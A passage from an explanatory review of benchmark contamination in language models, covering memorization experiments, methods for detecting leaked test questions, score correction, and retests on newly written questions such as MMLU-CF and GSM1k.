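where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. The first part, E, is the uncertainty that remains however far the model has got. The second part shrinks as the solution goes on. The logarithm of the chance of reciting the whole solution is minus the sum of these losses. If E is clearly above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length. If E is near zero and α is above 1, the sum approaches a limit, and the model can recite long solutions almost as reliably as short ones. Heavy contamination brought some models into this second state.

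The results also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most probable token. Raising it to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, and by a factor of about 2 in those with at most 10 copies. When a model is reciting a solution, one randomly chosen wrong token can make the rest go wrong. Multiple-choice tests scored by comparing probabilities don't have this randomness.

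Training on even one copy of MATH lowered almost all the models' loss on the test solutions below the level that the team estimates unlimited training on clean text could reach. The models had therefore retained something from a single exposure, though far too little to write out the solutions. This kind of weak memory may raise scores on multiple-choice tests.

More capable models might need fewer copies. The models in this experiment could solve almost no MATH problems on their own, so partial memories helped them little. A model that can solve most of a problem on its own might need to remember only a trick or the final answer. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that the thresholds could change with size.

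They also fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's official practice problems. This made the test solutions more probable if pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of the test, but less probable if it had included more than 10, apparently because the models were forgetting the memorized text faster than they were learning mathematics. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, so the two results may be compatible.

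### Reworded questions in fine-tuning

Rewording the problems wiped out the gain in these small models, but larger models can benefit from reworded questions. Yang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by more than 20 points by training it on reworded test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether training on semantic duplicates of some questions also helps with other questions from the same benchmark.

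Their main experiments used the murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each of the 250 items is a long story with two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer. MuSR's creators generated each story from a tree of facts, such as each suspect's motive and opportunity, so the team could make semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, or from a tree with some inessential branches changed.

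Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on inexact duplicates of half the mysteries in a benchmark, along with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the half that had no duplicates in training. Exact copies had the same effect. Fine-tuning on texts that resembled the mysteries but were not duplicates made little difference, so the shared topic does not explain the gain. Memorized answers cannot explain the gain on the second half either, so the model had probably learned how these particular puzzles work.

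The next experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the duplicates of MBPP tasks in Olmo 3's data that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They then used the mixture to fine-tune three models that had only been pretrained. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

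| Model | Clean fine-tuning data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Fine-tuning on the semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that the models had not seen in any form during this fine-tuning. The result is weakest for Olmo 3, whose contaminated and clean versions were level after five passes. Part of the later gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

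The amount of duplication may also be high for a test like MuSR. The estimate comes from MBPP, whose short beginners' tasks are widespread, while the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the part of Olmo 3's data that it searched. Because the team duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. After ten passes, the models had been trained on some version of each mystery 40 times.

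Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Training on duplicates of MBPP tasks raised accuracy by about 9 points on the duplicated tasks and 7 on the rest. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help much, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the original ZebraLogic puzzles, so this was a poor test of the effect of first exposure.

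To check whether the models had become better at reasoning or programming in general, the team paired each benchmark with a control test from a related area. The control scores stayed flat in the MuSR and ZebraLogic experiments with Olmo 3 Instruct. But with the MBPP duplicates, accuracy on HumanEval, the control test, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the models may have gained some general programming skill.

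The flat scores on the control tests are weak evidence that no gains carried over, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. The control for MuSR was True Detective, a set of mystery stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for random guessing. A test this hard for the model could easily fail to show a modest improvement in reasoning. In the realistic-dose experiment, Qwen3 improved slightly on True Detective. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

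The gains on unseen mysteries also make contamination harder to measure, because comparing leaked with clean questions from the same benchmark misses any gain that the two groups share. In the MuSR experiment with Olmo 3 Instruct, this comparison would have shown almost no contamination, although accuracy had risen by about 20 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that gains can also carry over between benchmarks. Training a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They suspect that the two sets contain similar questions.

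### What this implies for frontier models

The models in these experiments have at most 13 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 2 billion. Among these small models, the larger ones gain more from each exposure to the questions, but training on more text helps them forget.

Which effect is larger depends on the amount of training text per parameter, which varies a lot among commercial models. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the compute-optimal amount. For the 405-billion-parameter version, 15 trillion tokens is less than twice the compute-optimal amount. At that ratio, seeing the questions a few times raised the small models' scores by many points. The largest models may therefore be more vulnerable to contamination than the mid-sized ones.

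The experiments may also overstate how much extra text dilutes a leak. Researchers add clean text while holding the number of leaked copies fixed, but a developer who doubles the amount of web text may also double the number of copies. Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the whole collection, so in that case the extra text would not dilute the leak. Removing repeated documents would help, but it can miss pages that contain the same exam question and otherwise differ.

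Developers' estimates vary. Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's report on Llama 3, which puts the possible gain from contamination at up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that contamination had "very little effect". Both estimates are less certain because neither company assigned the leaked questions at random.

The stage at which a question leaks into training probably matters more than the number of copies. If a model sees a few copies early in pretraining, it can forget them while training on trillions of later tokens. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often make several passes over a small set of examples, and because they come last, little or no new text follows. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data therefore leaked at about the worst possible stage. OpenAI's contamination study for GPT-4 covered only pretraining,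 the stage that leaves the most time for forgetting.

Direct memorization can inflate a high score by only a limited amount, because it helps only with questions the model would otherwise miss. Suppose a model scored 87% on MMLU in 2024 and 29% of the questions had leaked, as Li and colleagues estimated. In the worst case, it answered every leaked question correctly from memory, and its accuracy on the rest was (87 − 29)/0.71, or about 82%. That 5-point inflation would be enough to reorder the leading models of that year, which were about a point apart, but not to make a weak model look strong. The limit is tighter on GPQA Diamond, where a model that scored 96% with a fifth of the questions leaked would still have answered at least 95% of the others correctly.

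This limit holds only if the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest and training on them does not help the model answer the others. But fine-tuning on semantic duplicates can raise the score on the other questions by 10 points or more.

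## How can contamination be detected when the training data is secret?

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can only look for traces of the questions in the finished model. Training on a text usually makes the model assign it a higher probability, and sometimes the model can reproduce parts of it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) covers more than 50 detection techniques. The main difficulty is that a text can also be probable, or easy to complete, even if the model was never trained on it.

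### The order of the questions

Benchmark makers publish their questions in a file, usually in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may give that order a higher probability than other orders, because it has learned which question follows which. There is no reason to expect this preference in a model that didn't train on the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this difference into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

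The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark file. The tester joins the questions in their published order and computes the log probability of the whole text, then does the same for m random shuffles. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, for example, p is 0.01 if the published order scores higher than all of them. A clean model would produce that result only once in a hundred tries.

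Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a faster version. They cut the file into blocks, typically 50, and shuffle only within each block. For block i they compute

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders).

Under the null hypothesis these differences average zero, and a standard t-test shows whether the actual average is too high to be chance.

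To see how sensitive the test is, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten small test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets with 10 or more copies and none of the three with a single copy. In further trials, the detection threshold was about four copies.

This test lets the tester fix the rate of false alarms in advance, which few other detectors do, but the guarantee fails if the questions' published order is not arbitrary. MMLU consists of 57 files, and Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 because the test flagged them for models that could not have seen them. One, GPT-2, is older than MMLU, and the other was trained only on biomedical literature. The remaining files gave p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral 7B, which suggests mild contamination but no longer proves it. In 28 tests of four models on other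 benchmarks, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science questions of ARC-Easy, which is borderline among so many tests.

A high p-value does not show that a model is uncontaminated either, because the test works only if long stretches of the benchmark file appear in the training data in their published order. Many real leaks are single questions scattered across quiz pages and blog posts. The test would probably miss even the heavy contamination in the experiments of Bordt and colleagues, who inserted single questions at random points in the training text.

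### The least probable words

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test for a single piece of text, called Min-K% probability. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very improbable, such as a rare name. After training on the text, the model is likely to give even those words a fair probability. The tester therefore takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

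Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and E is the number of selected tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so the score of a ten-token question depends on two tokens. The score is −5.8 if their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, and −2.0 if they are 0.2 and 0.1. The tester classifies a text as seen if its score is above a threshold.

A common measure for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues tested detectors on Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and articles about events from 2023, after the models' training. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, and a much simpler detector, which uses the probability of the whole text, reached 0.67. They then trained LLaMA 7B on text containing 200 items from each of four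 benchmarks, and Min-K% reached 0.86 and the simpler detector 0.84. The result depended heavily on how strongly the model had learned the text. With a learning rate ten times lower, the AUC of Min-K% on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

The Wikipedia result may overstate how well the method works, because old and new articles also differ in the people and events they mention. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three common assumptions behind such methods. On text from real pretraining collections, the methods could do about as badly as random guessing. Exam questions are hard to classify anyway because they are short, and Shi and colleagues found short texts harder to classify than long ones.

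Min-K% also tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. A refinement, Min-K%++, corrects for this, but it needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which are not available for closed models. Researchers are still producing new variants, though the experiments in *Gap-K%* (2026) use older models such as Pythia and the original LLaMA.

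### The order of the options

In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied shuffling to single questions. Four answer options can appear in 24 orders. The tester computes the log probability of the question with the options in each order and flags the question if the published order has the highest value.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was trained on 500 MMLU questions, and a contamination test was then run on those questions and 500 others. The test flagged 62% of the questions used in training after one pass and 97% after ten.

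False alarms are more of a problem. If the order of options were arbitrary, a model would give the published order the highest probability by chance in 1 of 24 clean questions, or about 4%. The precision and recall that Ni and colleagues report imply that, after one training pass, the test flagged about 20% of the questions they had left out. Many options have a natural order, such as numbers from small to large, and a model can give that order a higher probability without having seen the question. Some of these flags may also be correct, since Meta classed over 16% of MMLU's questions as contaminated for Llama 2.

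If the training data lists the options in a different order, the test has to check whether any of the 24 possible orders stands out from the rest. This version was 51% accurate after one training pass, which is about chance, and 80% accurate after ten. Ni and colleagues ran both versions on 35 open models and found the most signs of leakage in Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Restoring a hidden option

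All the tests so far need the probabilities that a model assigns to a text the tester chooses, and many commercial services don't provide these. Deng, Zhao and colleagues describe a test that works without them in *Investigating data contamination in modern benchmarks for large language models* (2024). The tester hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. A wrong option could be almost anything, so if the model restores it word for word, it was probably in the training data.

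*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used this method on 513 MMLU questions and six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. In one task, the model was told the right answer and had to restore a hidden wrong option. In the other, it had to restore the longest content word in the question. The study flagged a question if the restored option shared at least half of the original's words, or if the restored word was exactly right. On average it flagged 72.5% of the questions and concluded that the models had memorized the vast majority of them.

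The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because many of the gaps are easy to fill. In the counting question from the first section, the longest word is "counting":

> How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100, ____ both ends?

Most people would write "counting" or "including", and a language model could easily do the same. Option A, 75, is also fairly easy to restore, since it comes from a common mistake. Sometimes no guessing is needed. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios, for example, all have the same four options, so anyone who knows the format can work out the fourth from the other three.

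The study compares its results with random guessing, which would half-match an option about 5% of the time and almost never restore a missing word. But a model that understands the subject would do much better than chance on questions it had never seen. The separate results are also less striking than the total. On average, the models restored 47.4% of the missing words and half-matched 45.8% of the options, but they restored only 14.2% of the options exactly. The exact matches are the best evidence of memorization, though even they may include short or formulaic options.

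DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It half-matched 76.6% of the options, the most of any model, yet never restored an option or word exactly. The study attributes this to a diffuse kind of memory. A simpler explanation is that the program misread R1's output, since a long reply can contain half the words of an option without matching it exactly. R1 also answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in another part of the study, barely above chance, which again suggests a fault. Leaving R1 out would hardly change the average flagging rate.

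To separate exposure from good guessing, a tester needs to compare results with those on questions the models have not seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with newly generated questions on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all restored far fewer hidden options in the new questions than in three existing benchmarks. Exposure would produce this gap, but so would new options that are harder to guess. The models still restored a few of the new options, so the baseline for unseen questions is above zero.

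It also helps to compare models of the same size on the same questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) measured how much the MMLU options that models restored overlapped with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.41 and Llama-3.2-3B only 0.07. Both models were restoring the same options, so the predictability of those options alone can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-3B may have seen the questions, or it may just be better at writing plausible wrong answers.

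### Testing the detectors on planted leaks

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025, *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*) compared several detectors by deliberately training models on benchmark questions. For each model, they chose 600 questions that it was unlikely to have seen, because it answered them wrongly and assigned them relatively low probability. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten passes, then tested whether each detector could distinguish them from the other 300.

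The half-question method keeps only the last seven words of a question and flags the question if the model still picks the right option. The permutation method is the test by Ni and colleagues. Hidayat and colleagues also tried a version of it that compares only two options at a time, which needs less compute and so is practical for the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. In the n-gram method, the model writes out each option from the text before it, and the detector flags the question if at least one of the four generated options matches the original.

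The table shows F1 scores. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged questions that had leaked and recall R is the share of leaked questions that were flagged.

| Benchmark and model | Half-question | Permutation | Two-option permutation | N-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen 0.5B | 55.7% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 88.2% |
| MMLU, Qwen 7B | 56.9% | 78.6% | 82.7% | 81.9% |
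| MMLU, Gemma 7B | 68.6% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| MMLU, Llama 8B | 50.5% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| HellaSwag, Qwen 0.5B | 60.9% | 81.1% | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| HellaSwag, Qwen 7B | 67.9% | 77.7% | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| HellaSwag, Gemma 7B | 71.0% | 96.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| HellaSwag, Llama 8B | 68.7% | 85.4% | 96.8% | 100% |

Half of the questions had leaked, so a detector that flagged every question would score an F1 of 66.7%. The half-question method scores lower than that in four of the eight rows and only slightly higher in the others. The last seven words can be enough to answer a question that hadn't leaked, as with "from 25 to 100, counting both ends?"

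The n-gram method was best on HellaSwag in every case, but on MMLU it was best for only one model. HellaSwag's options are whole sentences that continue a short scene, so a model is unlikely to reproduce one by luck, while MMLU's options are often a few words or a number.

These scores would be lower on a benchmark with fewer leaked questions. A detector that catches 90% of leaked questions and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones would have an F1 score of 86% in this experiment, and about four in five of its flags would be correct. If only 10% of a benchmark had leaked, the same detector would flag 9 leaked questions and 18 clean ones in every hundred, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

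Hidayat and colleagues then ran the n-gram detector on the full benchmarks with several existing models. They dropped every question that at least one model had answered correctly and that the detector had flagged for that same model. This removed 6,547 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (46.6%) but only 38 of HellaSwag's 10,042 (0.38%). Scores fell on the shortened MMLU, with Qwen 7B losing up to 8% in science and technical subjects, but the ranking stayed largely the same, with Gemini 2.0 Flash first and GPT-4o close behind.

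Part of that fall comes from the procedure itself, which removes only questions that some model got right. If an uncontaminated model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the detector flags 30 at random, about 21 of the flagged questions will be ones it got right. Removing those 21 leaves 49 correct answers out of 79, or 62%. When Hidayat and colleagues removed all flagged questions, including those answered incorrectly, some scores went up and GPT-4o moved slightly ahead of Gemini.

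The flags are uncertain too. Moral scenarios had the most flags of any subject, but all its questions have the same options, and Hidayat and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives there. A flag also does not mean that the model gained anything. DeepSeek 7B, for example, answered only 39% of its flagged questions correctly.

### What the detectors miss

Each test has its own blind spots:

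| Test | What the tester needs | Clean questions it can flag | Leaks it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question order | probabilities for the whole file | files with a natural order | single questions on scattered pages |
| Min-K% | probabilities for the question | questions in common words | short questions, weakly learned text |
| Option order | probabilities for the question in every order | options with a natural order | copies with the options rearranged |
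| Hidden option and n-gram | written replies only | predictable or repeated options | copies without the options |

Almost all of these detectors have trouble with reworded questions. A reworded question may have different options or none, and it has no place in the benchmark's published order. A model that trains on it can learn the answer without learning the wording that the detectors look for. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that detectors that work without the training data assume that nobody has altered the test items or spread them through that data. Min-K% is a partial exception. Shi and colleagues found that its AUC was almost the same for reworded Wikipedia articles as for the originals, although differences between old and new articles may also explain this.

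Leaks in fine-tuning are also hard to detect because most tests depend on the probability of the question's wording, which can hardly change even as the model's score rises. Developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the answer, and in reinforcement learning it trains on its own replies. Leaks at this late stage are probably the ones that raise scores most. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) tried five detectors on eight benchmarks and four models. It found that leaks from instruction fine-tuning were especially difficult to detect and that the detectors agreed poorly with one another. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined how reinforcement learning changes the probabilities that these methods use.

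Planted leaks may be easier to find than natural ones, because training ten times on 300 questions leaves a much stronger trace than a few copies among trillions of tokens. The thesis *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025) tested several detectors on mathematics problems that had leaked naturally during pretraining. None reliably separated contaminated problems from clean ones, and combining the detectors didn't help much.

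Nourbakhsh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 systematic review of 55 studies. The review found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training, according to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that human-level AI is impossible, infer that contamination can rarely be ruled out. That inference is fair, but the same unreliability makes it hard to show that a particular high score is inflated. Even a correct finding of no contamination applies only to the model tested, since the next one may train on a newer web crawl that contains the questions, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

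### Correcting the score instead

Inference-time decontamination tries to remove the effect of a leak while the model answers, without identifying which questions leaked. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, developed a version for models fine-tuned from a known earlier model. They use the earlier model as a reference, assuming it has seen less of the benchmark.

A language model first converts each input token into an embedding. Chai and colleagues train a small second network to change these embeddings slightly, so that the fine-tuned model's answers move closer to the reference model's. They train it on 400 questions from the benchmark and let it change each number in an embedding by at most 0.001. The question and the model's parameters stay the same.

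To test the method, they fine-tuned three models on ordinary examples mixed with leaked MMLU questions, each repeated three times. They also fine-tuned versions without the leak. The table shows accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Model | Clean version | Contaminated version | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 89.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% |

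The correction was almost perfect for Mistral, but the other two models still scored 12 and 17 points too high. An older method, which rewrites each question before the model sees it, lowered the contaminated scores by less than 4 points. The leak had also raised accuracy on MMLU questions outside the leaked set by 7 to 12 points. A detector that searches for leaked questions would have missed this gain, but the new method removed most of it.

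A stronger correction does more damage to performance on other benchmarks. When Chai and colleagues allowed changes ten times as large, Llama 3 scored within about 3 points of its clean version, but it lost 10 points on a benchmark that had not leaked. At the original setting, the three models lost 1 to 4 points on that benchmark.

The method requires a suitable reference model and access to the embeddings of the model being tested, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. The results held up when as much as 30% of the benchmark had leaked to the reference model, but Chai and colleagues warn that a heavily contaminated one may not work. If fine-tuning taught the model something useful, pulling its answers back toward the earlier model could remove that too. In the experiments, the clean versions showed how far the correction should go, but a tester correcting a real score has no clean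 version to compare with.

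## Do scores fall when the questions are new?

The most direct way to check a score is to test the model on new questions of the same kind. This requires no access to the training data and can reveal leaks of reworded questions, which most detectors miss. But it cannot detect a gain that extends to every question of the same type, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues found with murder mysteries.

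The main difficulty is that the new questions may simply be harder. Take the counting question from the first section, which asks how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100. Asking about 30 to 90 instead tests the same skill. Asking how many of the numbers are even adds a step, so a model could fail the new question without ever having memorized the old one. In general,

old score − new score = inflation + added difficulty + chance.

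A retest measures only the left side. To learn anything about inflation, researchers have to estimate the other two terms or make them small.

### A replacement for MMLU

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a new test to replace MMLU. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from over 200 billion web documents and removed duplicates and badly formed items. GPT-4o rated the questions' difficulty from 0 to 9, and the team sampled 50,000 with difficulties centered on 6. They then kept 20,000 based on quality scores from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude.

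Models could have seen these questions too, since they came from public pages. So the team had GPT-4o reword them, shuffled the options, and replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the questions. For example, "What is the rule h\*x = x\*h called?" became "What is the term for the rule h\*x = x\*h?", and the new option replaced "Associativity rule". The team published half of the finished questions and kept the rest secret.

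GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret half of MMLU-CF. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on both sets of questions at each stage of the rewriting, which helps to explain the gap of 14.6 points:

| GPT-4o's score on | MMLU | MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| Reworded | 86.1% | 78.6% |
| Reworded, options shuffled | 85.0% | 77.9% |
| Reworded, options shuffled, some options replaced | 79.8% | 73.4% |

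The rewriting accounts for 6.4 of the 14.6 points. Most of that (4.5 points) comes from replacing answer options, which can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen it. The other 8.2 points were there before any rewriting. Leaks may explain some of them, but the team also chose harder questions on purpose. GPT-4o had rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below level 4.

The better evidence of contamination is that the same changes lowered scores more on MMLU than on the new questions. Rewording and shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions, and all three changes together lowered it by 8.2 and 6.4. If the changes made both sets harder by the same amount, memory of MMLU's original form added 1 to 2 points to GPT-4o's score. By the same calculation, it added 1.6 to 2.2 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 to 2.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. These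 estimates may be low, because some memorized answers still help after rewording and the new questions may have leaked as well. Still, the experiment doesn't show that contamination caused most of the 14.6 points.

The ranking of the 50 models in Zhao and colleagues' table changed less than they suggest when they report a considerable change. The top five kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two tests works out at about 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. A high correlation is easy to reach when the models range from 38% to 92% on MMLU. Models with similar scores did change places. Qwen2-72B fell from 13th to 20th, and Gemma 2 27B rose from 25th to 19th. Some of this movement may have occurred because the MMLU scores were not all measured in the same way.

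### Matching the difficulty

Two studies from 2024 controlled difficulty much better. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a test built to match the school math test GSM8K. Neither test is multiple-choice, but comparing scores on old and new questions works the same way. For each new problem, human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote one with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. The team then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

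People found the two tests about equally hard. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Another group, asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, was right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The table shows some of the results. The last column repeats the comparison with different sample problems in the prompt and a slightly different answer format. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

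| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
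| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Scores fell consistently for Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models, and to a lesser extent for Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama. Scores for the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, mostly did not fall. With tests of this size, a drop of up to about 3 points can occur by chance, and the last column shows how much a single model's result depends on the prompt, so the pattern across a model family is more reliable than any one row.

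A model whose score does not drop on new questions may still have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models can solve new problems of this kind whether or not the old ones leaked. Mistral's results support this, because scores fell for its smaller models but not for Mistral Large, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data carefully for its largest model only. Models whose scores fell could also solve new arithmetic problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on them but still got half right.

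Leaked questions are probably not the only cause of the drops. Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7 points even though the model assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its synthetic training data exposed it to the solution methods without the problems.

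Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for a twin, which they call a retro-holdout. They worked on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat popular errors. One question asks when brain plasticity stops, and the right answer is that it lasts through adulthood. The team wrote new questions for the category of misconceptions, leaving out those that TruthfulQA's makers had selected because an early GPT-3 model got them wrong. They revised the new set until it passed four tests:

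- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets.
- The embeddings of the new questions were about as similar to one another as those of the old ones.
- A small language model trained to tell the two sets apart was right only 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- People who had to find the new question among three succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly less than by guessing.

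Twenty newer models then took both tests, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new one. GPT-3.5's score fell by 13.1 points, GPT-4's by 11.1 and Mistral 7B's by 8.5. Claude, Gemma and Phi-2 also had inflated scores.

GPT and Claude models' scores did not fall much on the new arithmetic questions in GSM1k, so whether scores fall may depend on the type of question. A model can work out an arithmetic answer it has never seen, but it has to know the facts to answer a question about brain plasticity. If the type of question does matter, tests of knowledge such as MMLU and MedQA are more vulnerable to contamination than tests of reasoning.

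The four tests cannot prove that the two sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in difficulty was 7 to 8 points. These models were also weak, and Haimes and colleagues point out that a weak model may score the same on two tests that differ in their hardest questions. An undetected difference in difficulty could therefore explain a gap of 5 points, but probably not one of 16. GSM1k did not fully meet the standard either. When the team ran its tests on the 50 GSM1k problems published by then, the small language model distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly more often than chance.

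### Comparing a model with its peers

Another approach is to accept that the new test may be harder and measure by how much. If 20 models lose about 10 points on the new test and another loses 25, the old score of the model that lost 25 is suspicious. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turned this idea into a statistical test.

The tester runs a group of reference models on both tests and fits a smooth curve H, which converts a score on the new test into the score to expect on the old one. If the model under test scores S on the old test and R on the new one, the estimated inflation is

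δ = S − H(R).

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the new test. Reference models with that score would get 37% on the old test, but this model gets 72%, so the difference, δ, is 35 points. To check whether δ could be due to chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with randomly resampled questions and reference models.

The table by Zhao and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much Qwen2-72B's MMLU score is inflated. Qwen2-72B scored 63.7% on MMLU-CF and 82.3% on MMLU. The five other models within about a point of it on MMLU-CF averaged 77.4% on MMLU. Its estimated inflation is therefore about 5 points, although its score was 18.6 points lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU.

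Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated, and its estimates closely followed the true inflation. They then examined well-known models of the time, using reworded questions and new ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. None of the 20 reference models did significantly worse on reworded questions. On new questions, the estimated inflation was 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 7.6 for Llama 3 70B on the science questions of ARC. For the larger Yi model, it was about 6 points on ARC and HellaSwag. No reference model had a significant result on MMLU.

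That does not show that MMLU is uncontaminated, because the method only compares models with one another. If a leak had raised all the reference models by 5 points, those points would show up on the curve as a difference in difficulty. This hardly matters for choosing between models, but it does matter for interpreting a score of 88%.

The new test also has to use a format similar to the original's. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another math test, Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by 39 points. MathQA required the answer letter at once, while GSM8K let the model reason first, and they think this difference explains much of the gap.

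### Retests of newer models

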